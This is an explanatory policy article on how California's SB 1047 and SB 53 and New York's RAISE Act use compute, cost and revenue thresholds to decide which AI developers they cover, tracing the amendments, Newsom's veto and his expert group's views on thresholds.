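# How California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act decide which AI developers they cover

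## What is a coverage trigger, and what do these three measures require?

SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state measures on the most powerful artificial intelligence models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then a heavily amended version in March 2026. All three address the worry that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a ruinous cyberattack or commit serious crimes with no human in charge. Only a few companies have the chips and money to train these models, so the drafters in both states needed a test that would cover those companies and exclude the rest of the industry.

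A coverage trigger is the part of a law that determines whether the law applies to a particular model or company. It does not set the duties, and meeting it does not establish that a model is dangerous. Because nobody can look up how dangerous a model is, lawmakers pick a number that a company can look up and hope it tracks the danger.

### What to measure, and on what

To write a coverage trigger, drafters choose a quantity, such as the amount of computing that went into a model, the price of that computing, or a company's yearly revenue. They also choose whether to measure it for one model, which makes a model-level trigger, or for the whole company, which makes a developer-level trigger. Cost can be used at either level. "More than $100 million to train this model" is a model-level test, while "more than $100 million on training in total" is a developer-level test. The RAISE Act as first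 passed used both tests.

A hypothetical startup with $20 million in revenue raises a lot of capital and spends $150 million on computing for a single model, using far more compute than the threshold in all three measures. An established software firm with $5 billion in revenue trains only small models. A test of compute or its cost would cover only the startup, while a test of revenue alone would cover only the software firm. SB 53 tests compute first, then uses revenue to decide which covered developers belong in its upper tier, so the startup falls in the lower tier and the software firm is not covered.

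Even a model-level trigger places duties, such as publishing a safety plan, on a person or company. In the final text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the "developer" was whoever first trained a model that met the tests, or whoever fine-tuned one (trained an existing model further) on a large enough scale. A company uses the records of a training run to check whether it meets a model-level test, and its accounts to check a revenue test. It knows last year's revenue before it starts training, but it can only estimate a planned run's compute until the run ends. SB 53 deals with this by also counting a person who has begun training and "intends to use" enough compute.

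### What 10^26 operations means

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, that a developer's chips carry out to train a model. The threshold in all three measures is 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. Researchers usually estimate the figure for a language model with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The 6 comes from the operations each parameter requires per token, roughly two to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the 10^26 threshold.

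An Nvidia H100, a standard training chip in 2024, peaks at about 10^15 operations a second at the usual precision, and a large training run might get 40 percent of that. At that rate, 20,000 H100s would need nearly five months to perform 10^26 operations.

The threshold of 10^26 operations is a total, not a speed. The law blog Inside Global Tech mistakenly gave SB 1047's threshold as 10^26 operations "per second". The bill did use a per-second figure to define a "computing cluster", which had to be able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second. It required operators of these clusters to check on big customers. A cluster running at that speed would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

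California took SB 1047's threshold from the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order told companies to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", until the Commerce Department settled on its own definition. Inside Global Tech and MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, an article from a firm that follows state legislation, both note that the two thresholds match. SB 1047 as introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), also copied that phrase and the order's definition of a computing cluster, including the 100-gigabit network. It left out the order's much lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

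President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, before SB 53 and the RAISE Act became law. Both laws use a threshold that came from the order.

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations counts as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties to test it, reduce its risks and report incidents. Outside estimates put OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest model on the market when Biden signed the order, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold but a fifth of the American one. The European threshold creates a presumption that a company may try to rebut, and the European Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. The state laws make 10^26 part of the definition itself, so a developer above it cannot avoid coverage by showing that its model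 is harmless, and no official can extend coverage to a model below it.

### The three measures

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Its sponsors, which in California means the outside groups that back a bill, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, according to a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill applied to any "covered model", defined by tests of both compute and cost. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build the capability to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could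 cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited release if the risk was unreasonable. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, undergo a yearly compliance audit by an outside auditor. Both houses had passed the bill by 29 August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) highlighted his concerns about which models it covered.

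Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. Newsom signed it on 29 September, a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The final text, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), mainly requires companies to publish information. It applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models (trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The main duties are to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the company handles catastrophic risk, and to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Employees who work on these risks get whistleblower protection. The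 law doesn't require audits or ban the release of risky models.

SB 53 covers every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. Those with more than $500 million in revenue are "large frontier developers" and have heavier duties, including the framework requirement. Frontier developers below that threshold still have to publish a basic transparency report and report incidents.

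Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. Governor Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers later pass a bill making agreed changes, known in New York as chapter amendments. The first version, as described in the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), was much like SB 1047. It required large developers to publish a safety and security protocol, hire an independent auditor each year and hold back any model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amended act, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, drops the audit and the ban and copies most of SB 53's duties, but keeps a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

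### Why the trigger mattered more in SB 1047

A trigger can wrongly cover a developer who poses no special danger or miss one who does. How serious either mistake is depends on what the law requires of the developers it covers.

Under SB 1047, a small company covered by accident would have had to pay for auditors and safety tests and accept legal liability for its judgment about what its model might do. For a violation that caused harm or posed an imminent threat, the attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of the model's compute cost, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model with a compute cost of $100 million, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million, the same sums that New York lawmakers later wrote into the first version of the RAISE Act. Missing a dangerous model would also have been serious, because its developer would have escaped the bill's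 ban on unreasonably risky releases. Heavy duties also give developers a reason to stop training just short of the threshold.

SB 1047's defenders answered the complaint that its duties were too heavy by saying how few developers the trigger would cover. When the Assembly privacy committee argued in June 2024 that the requirements were "not onerous", its first point was that they reached only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. The same analysis described these models as so advanced "that they are not yet known to exist".

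Covering a developer unnecessarily, or missing one, matters less under SB 53 than under SB 1047. A company that crosses the compute line but has modest revenue must publish seven items about each new model, including its release date, languages and intended uses, most of which would appear in an ordinary product announcement. The biggest developers must also publish a framework, but this added little work, since the Legislature's findings say they had already made publishing one an industry practice. *CalCompute* (2025), an analysis of a July draft by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, stressed that the bill, unlike SB 1047, did not require a developer to keep the ability to shut a model down. If the trigger misses a developer, the public mainly loses information.

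Still, crossing the revenue threshold has real consequences, though they are far less serious than those of crossing SB 1047's threshold. In California, a large frontier developer that breaks its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In New York, under the amended act, a company in the upper tier may not develop or deploy a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee.

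### The triggers by date

The California Legislature amended SB 1047 ten times between 20 March and 22 August 2024, but not every amendment changed the trigger. The Legislature's print of 16 April, for example, shows several duties rewritten but no change to the definition of a covered model. SB 53 went through fewer versions but bigger changes. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the amendments of 5 September 2025, which made the last of these changes. The first version of the RAISE Act also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

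| Date | Measure | Trigger | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | SB 1047, as introduced | Model trained with over 10^26 operations in 2024, or of similar performance or general capability | California Legislature |
| 16 April 2024 | SB 1047 | Model trained with over 10^26 operations, or with enough compute to match or beat such a model of 2024 | California Legislature |
| 5 June 2024 | SB 1047 | Compute cost above $100 million added to the test | MultiState |
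| 18 June 2024 | SB 1047, committee amendments | Model above 10^26 operations and $100 million, or a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Assembly privacy committee |
| 22 August 2024 | SB 1047, final text | As on 18 June, but the fine-tuning must also cost over $10 million | California Legislature |
| June 2025 | RAISE Act, as passed | Developer that spent over $5 million on one frontier model and over $100 million in total; a frontier model took over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, or came from one by distillation | Cooley |
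| 8 July 2025 | SB 53 | Developer of a foundation model above 10^26 operations | Assembly privacy committee |
| 16 July 2025 | SB 53, committee amendments | As on 8 July, plus annual revenue above $100 million | Assembly privacy committee |
| 5 September 2025 | SB 53, as signed on 29 September | Lower tier: developer of a foundation model above 10^26 operations. Upper tier: the same, with over $500 million in revenue the year before, affiliates included | Assembly privacy committee |
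| 27 March 2026 | RAISE Act, as amended | The same two tiers as SB 53 | Cooley |

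## How did SB 1047 decide which models it covered?

SB 1047's definition of "covered model" started broad and became much narrower. Most of the narrowing came in June 2024, and the rule for fine-tuned models changed again in August.

### Compute, or performance to match

The 7 February text of SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", and any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on the benchmarks, or standard tests, commonly used for the industry's leading models. Another clause covered models that scored below the threshold on one benchmark but had similar general ability, so a developer could not avoid coverage because of a single poor result.

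Read literally, the words "in 2024" limited the plain compute test to models trained that year. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, described the words as a drafting leftover, and Wiener agreed to remove them. In the 16 April version of the bill, the California Legislature kept the year only in the second test, as a fixed reference point. Under that test, a model now qualified if it used enough compute that it could be expected to match or beat a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

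The performance clause mattered because developers keep learning to get better performance from the same amount of compute. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every year. A model as good as a 10^26 model of 2024 would then need 5 × 10^25 operations in 2025 and 2.5 × 10^25 in 2026. The compute test would have missed both models, but the performance clause would have covered them. The Senate committee gave this as the clause's purpose.

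The same analysis quotes Wiener's case for starting at 10^26 operations. He argued that a model's average performance rises predictably with training compute, although performance on any one task is harder to predict. The largest models so far had probably used only about 10^25 operations, and safety testing suggested that they showed warning signs but did not yet have hazardous capabilities. He therefore thought it prudent to require tests once developers went well beyond that size. Wiener was placing the threshold beyond the models already tested and did not claim that models became dangerous at that point.

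A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce replied that such thresholds would be obsolete within a year. It also called the definition both too broad and too narrow, because a small malicious model could do more harm than a large one in responsible hands. The performance clause partly addressed the concern about obsolescence, but it made the definition harder to apply. A developer can add up computing operations, but to apply the clause it would have had to forecast, before training, how its model would compare with a hypothetical model from 2024. The coalition complained that nobody could tell what the definition meant in practice, and the Senate Judiciary Committee partly agreed. The committee asked who would decide which benchmarks were commonly used, and Wiener promised to make the test clearer.

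Under the early bill, a developer could skip most of the duties for a covered model by certifying that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The April print called this a "limited duty exemption". A model qualified if it would score lower than another model on every relevant benchmark and have no greater general ability, provided that the other model plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or already had the exemption.

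### The $100 million condition

The California Legislature made the biggest change in the 5 June version of the bill, when it deleted the performance clause. A covered model now had to meet both of two conditions: training it had to take more than 10^26 operations, and that computing had to cost more than $100 million.

The bill joined the two tests with "and", so it covered a model only if the model met both. It would not have covered a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations for $125 million, which fails the compute test, or one trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $83 million, which fails the cost test.

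To calculate this cost, a developer had to price its computing at the average market rate for cloud compute, which is what companies charge to rent out the chips in their data centres. That rate would have applied even if the developer owned its chips or had negotiated a discount. Salaries and data did not count.

The June version of the bill used prices "at the time of training". Two weeks later, amendments described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) changed this to the start of training, the wording that the law firm Orrick (2024) quoted in July. A big run can last for months, so a fixed date let the developer settle the price before the run began, and a later fall in prices would make no difference. The developer made the assessment itself, and the assessment only had to be reasonable. Cloud companies charge by the hour rather than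 by the operation, so the developer would have had to estimate how many useful operations it got from each hour, which left some room for judgment.

Supporters already used the $100 million figure to describe the models they had in mind. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page from the bill's sponsors that still mentions models "with similar capabilities", puts the cost of a covered model at over $100 million. Encode Justice gave the Assembly committee the same figure for a model of 10^26 operations. Making the figure a legal condition would exclude models of that size if falling computing prices brought their cost below $100 million, even though the change could look like a small clarification.

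In a statement quoted by MultiState, Wiener said the bill was now "focusing its requirements on the well-resourced developers" of the most powerful models. Inside Global Tech also read the cost test as a way to leave out models from small companies. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, blamed the change on industry lobbyists and exaggerated claims about the bill, which he thought had made Wiener feel bullied.

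Mowshowitz objected most to the new definition's long-term effect, writing, "Where the law previously strengthened over time, now it weakens further." The performance clause would have lowered the compute a model needed to qualify as training methods improved, whereas the cost test would raise it as computing got cheaper.

The Assembly committee then abolished the limited duty exemption. The Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers had to judge a model's safety before training it, but had to train it to learn whether it was safe. The committee agreed that this was confusing. It added that the bill was based on the assumption that models above a certain compute threshold were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them. Mowshowitz had valued the exemption as the bill's protection for harmless models. After June, only the definition could exclude such models,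 and developers had the full duties for every model that met both tests.

The committee also rewrote the definition of "developer". The earlier text covered anyone who created, owned or had responsibility for a model, but exempted several kinds of business, including a "computing cluster". The committee wondered whether OpenAI could buy a cluster, train its next model there and no longer count as a developer. The new definition covered whoever trained the model. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists the new text under 20 June.

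### What 10^26 operations cost

To see how the two tests interacted, take an Nvidia H100 that performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second:

4 × 10^14 operations × 3,600 seconds = 1.44 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour

10^26 ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

Nesov (2024), in *Musings on LLM Scale (Jul 2024)*, assumed a price of $2 an hour for an H100. At that price, 10^26 operations cost about $139 million, well above the bill's $100 million threshold. The cost falls to $100 million at about $1.44 an hour ($100 million divided by 69 million chip-hours). At lower prices, a training run must use more than 10^26 operations before the bill applies.

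| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Smallest run covered |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | Just over 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | Just over 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | Just over 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | Just over 2.88 × 10^26 |

A chip that works twice as fast for the same hourly price has the same effect as halving the price, because both halve the cost per operation.

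At $2 an hour per H100, any training run large enough to meet the compute test would also meet the cost test, so only the compute test mattered. Nesov calculated that 25,000 H100s would use up $100 million in about 80 days. At the speed assumed here, they would have performed only about 7 × 10^25 operations by then, too few to meet the compute test. If the price fell below $1.44, any run that cost more than $100 million would also meet the compute test, so only the cost test would matter.

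Opinions differed on how soon a training run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had made a rough estimate a few months earlier in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024). Mowshowitz reported Clark's results as about $70 million for 10^26 operations, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older Nvidia chip. On the lower figure, a run of that size already cost too little to qualify when the Legislature added the cost test. Clark expected the next generation of chips to reduce the cost much further, and Mowshowitz thought it would probably fall below $100 million within the year.

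From 2026, the bill would have adjusted its dollar figures each year for California consumer prices. Inflation of 3 percent would have raised the $100 million threshold to $103 million and the break-even price to about $1.48. The bill did not adjust for the falling price of computing.

From 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds by regulation, but the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* from August confirms that it could not change the dollar thresholds. A newly trained model that cost less than $100 million would therefore have stayed outside the bill, however low the agency set the compute threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said in June that the Legislature might have to change the dollar threshold if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved capable of causing critical harm.

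How much this would have weakened the bill depends on whether a model is dangerous because it is at the frontier or because it has a particular ability. Mowshowitz, though annoyed, thought the practical loss might be small. He expected the leading companies to soon spend far more than $100 million on a model, so any model under the limit would be weaker than models that had already gone through the bill's tests. Nesov's article quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that some models then in training cost closer to $1 billion.

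A model that can help someone make a biological weapon keeps that ability when better models appear, and cheaper computing lets more people train one like it. Because SB 1047 defined critical harm in absolute terms, it is hard to justify a cost test that exempts increasingly large models as computing gets cheaper. The Assembly committee did see a case for raising the compute threshold. Models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, and in five years it might make no sense to test them rigorously when others were ten or a thousand times larger. But the committee wanted that decision to depend on evidence about the models, and the cost test would have raised the threshold regardless of the evidence.

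### Start-ups and the moving threshold

The cost test did not reassure start-up founders and investors. In the summer of 2024 they told Wiener that the threshold was arbitrary and would shift, so the bill would apply to start-ups. They worried partly that computing would soon be cheap enough for a small company to afford 10^26 operations.

That fear was reasonable under the February definition. A start-up would have become covered as soon as it could afford 10^26 operations, or earlier if better training methods let it match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations while using fewer. Under the June definition, falling prices would instead have reduced coverage. If the price of 10^26 operations had fallen to $60 million, a start-up could have bought them and remained outside the bill.

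Supporters made this their main reply. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Guide to SB 1047*, told anyone spending less than $100 million on training a model, and less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered one, that "this law does not apply to you, at all". Only another law could change that. The only significant exception was companies that rented out very large computing clusters. He objected to companies calling themselves the "little guy" when they could spend $100 million on computing for one model.

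The reply deals with falling prices. The agency's power from 2027 would also have been limited, because it could not have changed the dollar figures. The reply is less convincing about which developers are small, because a start-up with little revenue but enough investment to pay for one huge training run would have had the same duties as Google.

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Assembly committee that the bill gave special treatment to the biggest existing models and to models built on top of them. It predicted that this would lead to fewer new models built from scratch and strengthen the position of the leading companies. The cost test gave newcomers more room to train modest models, but it didn't help those that wanted to compete at the frontier.

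### Fine-tuned models

Some developers release a model's weights so that anyone can download them and train the model further. SB 1047 needed a rule for when responsibility for the modified model passed from the original developer to the person who changed it.

Early prints of the bill defined a "derivative model" to include any modified copy of a model and exclude only an "entirely independently trained" one. Someone could spend heavily on further training an open model and still have only a derivative, and the original developer might be held responsible for it. Mowshowitz considered this the bill's most serious flaw.

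Under the 5 June version of the bill, a fine-tuned model no longer counted as a derivative if the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the compute that had gone into the original model. Mowshowitz, who had suggested something similar, welcomed the change. Anyone applying the rule to a fine-tuned model needed to know how much compute the original had taken, so the bill also required the original developer to supply that information.

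On 18 June the Assembly committee replaced the 25 percent threshold for fine-tuning with a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations. The two rules give similar results for an original model trained with 10^26 operations, since a quarter of that is 2.5 × 10^25. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, a quarter is 2.5 × 10^26, more than eight times the fixed figure. A developer fine-tuning one of the largest models would therefore have become responsible for it after using much less compute than under the percentage rule. Fine-tuning a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations also created a new covered model, with its own developer and duties.

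The committee doubted its own threshold for fine-tuning. It noted that OpenAI's models begin to change their behaviour after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. Leaked specifications, which the committee treated with some caution, suggested that GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Yet the original developer would have had to guarantee the model's safety against any fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the compute in a model trained with 10^26 operations. The committee wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible."

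Lowering the figure would have eased the burden on the original developer but also imposed the full duties on much smaller companies that adapted someone else's model. Open-model developers worried about both outcomes. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* argued that the bill's next version would still make it hard to develop or use large open models in California, because the original developer had to prevent harmful modifications by others. The committee kept the figure at 3 × 10^25 and allowed it to be changed from 2027, when there might be better evidence.

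That left people who fine-tuned open models exposed to a future cut in the compute threshold. In August, Wiener added a cost test to protect them. The final text kept the compute figure and added that the fine-tuning must cost more than $10 million, at the average market price of cloud compute when it began. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the cost test a "permanent" threshold to protect open-source development and stressed that no agency could change it.

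At 2024 prices, the $10 million test excluded no one beyond those the compute threshold already excluded. Using the threshold amount of 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million at $2 a chip-hour, and the price would have had to fall below 48 cents for the $10 million test to make a difference. The test was useful because it limited what the agency could do later. Even if the agency had cut the compute threshold drastically, a company paying $2 a chip-hour could have used up to about 7 × 10^24 operations on fine-tuning without becoming a developer under the bill.

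Calvin also described a fix for a problem specific to open models, which is that other people may already have fine-tuned a downloaded model by an unknown amount. The August text counted only the fine-tuning that a person did themselves, so other people's earlier work could not push them over the threshold. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to deal with anyone who split a large run among several companies to stay below the threshold.

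Calvin's explanation of the $10 million threshold refers to open-source developers and does not mention Anthropic, whose letters are sometimes taken as the reason for the August amendments as a whole. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if lawmakers amended it. After the August changes, Anthropic (2024) described the new version to Newsom as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company now believed that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain.

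In July, according to Foley & Lardner's summary of the bill, a covered model's derivatives included copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, regardless of cost. The final version, drafted in August, also required this fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this meant that spending $50,000 to fine-tune a copy would not make it a covered model or a derivative of one, even though such a cheap run can be enough to remove a model's safeguards. This was probably a drafting mistake, since other provisions still required the original developer to assess the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning. No court had to resolve the question because Newsom vetoed the bill.

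## What did the veto and the governor's experts say about thresholds?

Newsom objected mainly to the thresholds that decided which models SB 1047 covered. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that the debate was about whether to regulate models based on their cost and computing or to "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". He thought the bill had made the wrong choice, and he asked a group of academics to help California find a better approach. In June 2025 the group agreed that compute was a crude measure of risk but found no replacement that was ready to use.

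### Newsom's case against the trigger

Newsom feared that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models would make people feel safer than they were. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote. He also objected that the bill's duties did not depend on whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or involved critical decisions or sensitive data, and he thought they would burden "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

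The complaint that small models can be as dangerous as large ones is a reason to cover more models, while the complaint that a large model doing routine work needs no special rules is a reason to cover fewer. But the complaint about use could also widen coverage. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, quotes two reporters who said that small models sometimes help run electrical grids or handle medical records, while large ones may do customer service. A law based on use would add the grid software and drop the customer-service chatbot. Someone could reasonably want both changes, but Newsom did not propose a trigger that would make them, and his veto left models of all sizes without SB 1047's rules.

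Newsom was right that a specialised model can be dangerous. A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a drug-design system so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. The system generated 40,000 potential chemical weapons within six hours, including new molecules that might be deadlier than known agents. No model had come near 10^26 operations by then, so SB 1047's compute test would not have covered this one. But lawmakers could have covered such models by adding a second, lower threshold, as Biden's executive order had done for biological models, and Newsom could have asked for one.

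Newsom's complaint about use suits some harms better than others. If a company uses a model to reject job applicants unfairly, the use matters most, and the same model may be harmless elsewhere. But SB 1047 dealt with weapons and cyberattacks. Someone seeking help with a pathogen may use the same general chatbot that others use for recipes, so sorting models by their intended setting would not single it out. Newsom's remark about basic functions was also misleading, because the bill's main duties fell on whoever trained the model. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would not have had to write a safety protocol.

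Newsom wanted a framework that could "keep pace with the technology itself". The final bill partly did this by letting a state agency change its compute thresholds, but not its dollar thresholds.

### What the bill's supporters replied

In a statement from his office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener said that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. He said he would have welcomed these comments while the bill could still be amended, and he called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

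Mowshowitz did not believe that Newsom vetoed the bill because it covered too little. He argued that a lower threshold would have made a veto more likely. Only weeks earlier, Newsom had warned about the bill's "chilling effect". Mowshowitz attributed the veto to worries about the industry, successful lobbying or presidential ambition. He may have been right about the motive, but compute could still be a poor test of danger.

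Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from the month after the veto, gives a better answer by defending compute thresholds as a way to find dangerous abilities that no model has yet but the next generation might. The most capable language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new abilities would probably appear in such models first. A regulator could set the threshold above GPT-4's training compute and below the next generation's, require tests of every model over it, and raise it if the tests found nothing dangerous. Restrictions on a model would depend on its results. Without a threshold, developers would have to run expensive tests on every new model, which large companies could afford more easily than start-ups.

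This undermines the choice Newsom presented between measuring compute and evaluating actual risk. SB 1047 did both. Compute and cost determined which developers had to assess their models, and the ban on release depended on the risk they found. The argument is weaker once a dangerous ability has appeared, because better training methods later let smaller models acquire it. The essay leaves open whether the threshold should then rise as frontier models use more compute or fall to cover the smaller models.

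Supporters also doubted that rules based on use would be less burdensome. Mowshowitz expected a growing list of things that every company deploying AI would have to ensure or prevent. He quoted the policy writer Dean Ball, who pointed out that California already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI. Such a rule can apply to thousands of businesses that will never train a model.

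### The Working Group's four kinds of threshold

To lead the work on a new approach, Newsom chose Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. Their Working Group published a draft report on 18 March 2025 and the final version on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes no position on any particular bill, but it has a chapter on "scoping", or deciding which companies a policy covers.

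The governor's experts accepted that any threshold is imperfect. Risk usually rises gradually, but a threshold treats two nearly identical companies differently if they fall on either side of it. Lawmakers still use thresholds. For example, the Federal Reserve gives extra scrutiny to American banks with at least $250 billion in assets. The experts' chapter on thresholds divides the possible measures for AI into four groups, each with a precedent from another field.

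| Kind of threshold | Example for AI | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Number of employees | Businesses with at most 10 employees are exempt from some US workplace-injury records |
| Cost-level | Compute-related cost of developing a model | US factories need a permit if they could emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the industry |
| Model-level | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products in the US may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
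| Impact-level | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties |

Bommasani and colleagues used "model-level" mainly for what a model can do, and put training compute in the cost-level group. Their usage is narrower than in the term "model-level trigger", which covers any test of a single model.

They started from the principle that the threshold should match the purpose of the law. To protect start-ups, lawmakers might exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. To prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, they might test models for that ability. If they were worried about disruption from very widespread use, they might look at a model's impact.

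A measure that suits the purpose may still be impractical, so the authors added three criteria. The first is how early developers can find out that they are covered. A developer can estimate compute while budgeting for a training run, but it cannot get test results until the model exists or measure the model's impact until people use it. A rule about handling training data does little good if the developer learns only after release that the rule applied.

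The second is how easily people can measure the quantity and agree on the method. SB 1047's original performance clause did badly on both.

The third is whether outsiders can check the answer. They can repeat a test of a model's abilities, but they may need to monitor the developer's computing resources to verify its training compute, and they may have no way to check the size of its training data. Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier AI policy in New York to show that letting companies alone decide whether a rule covers them can lead to widespread "null compliance", in which the policy exists but has little effect. SB 1047's cost test carried some of this risk because developers assessed their own computing costs.

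### Compute as a first filter

Training compute does fairly well on these criteria. Developers can estimate it in advance, reasonably authoritative methods exist for counting it, and companies that run computing facilities may be able to verify it. The experts still advised against using it alone. Different kinds of model, such as those for text and images, need very different amounts of compute, and better training methods quickly make a fixed threshold out of date. Compute also doesn't show how many people will use a model or what they will use it for.

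Newer training methods also make operations harder to count. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 operations to train a small model on text written by a larger one, which itself took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. If the company counts only its own run, it has used a twentieth of the American threshold of 10^26. If it must also count the larger model's training, it has used more than twice the threshold. Lawmakers have to choose one of these rules in addition to setting the threshold.

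A different problem is that the training total leaves out inference, the computing a model does when it answers a question. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 perform better partly because they do more of it. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, responded in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, their comment on the March draft. They argued that training still matters because, if two models do the same amount of inference, the one with more training compute tends to do better. If they are right, compute remains a useful way to rank models even as the level that signals danger changes.

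Bommasani and colleagues concluded that if lawmakers used compute thresholds at all, the thresholds might work best as an easy first filter to identify developers that deserve a closer look. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, had suggested the same for general-purpose models. They expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give lawmakers time to adjust.

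The Working Group's evidence from the months after the veto gives some support to looking at the biggest developers first. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a virology test. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early-warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. All three were general-purpose models from leading companies. But DeepSeek's R1 showed that developers could reach a given level of performance with less compute than before.

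A filter does not solve the problem Newsom raised about small models, because a model below the compute threshold never gets the closer look. Regulators would need another way to find it, such as a test of dangerous abilities or a count of users. These measures come closest to the "actual risks" in Newsom's message. The authors considered both promising but not yet practical for use in a law, because nobody had settled which risk tests were trustworthy enough and the developer of an open model may not know who is using it.

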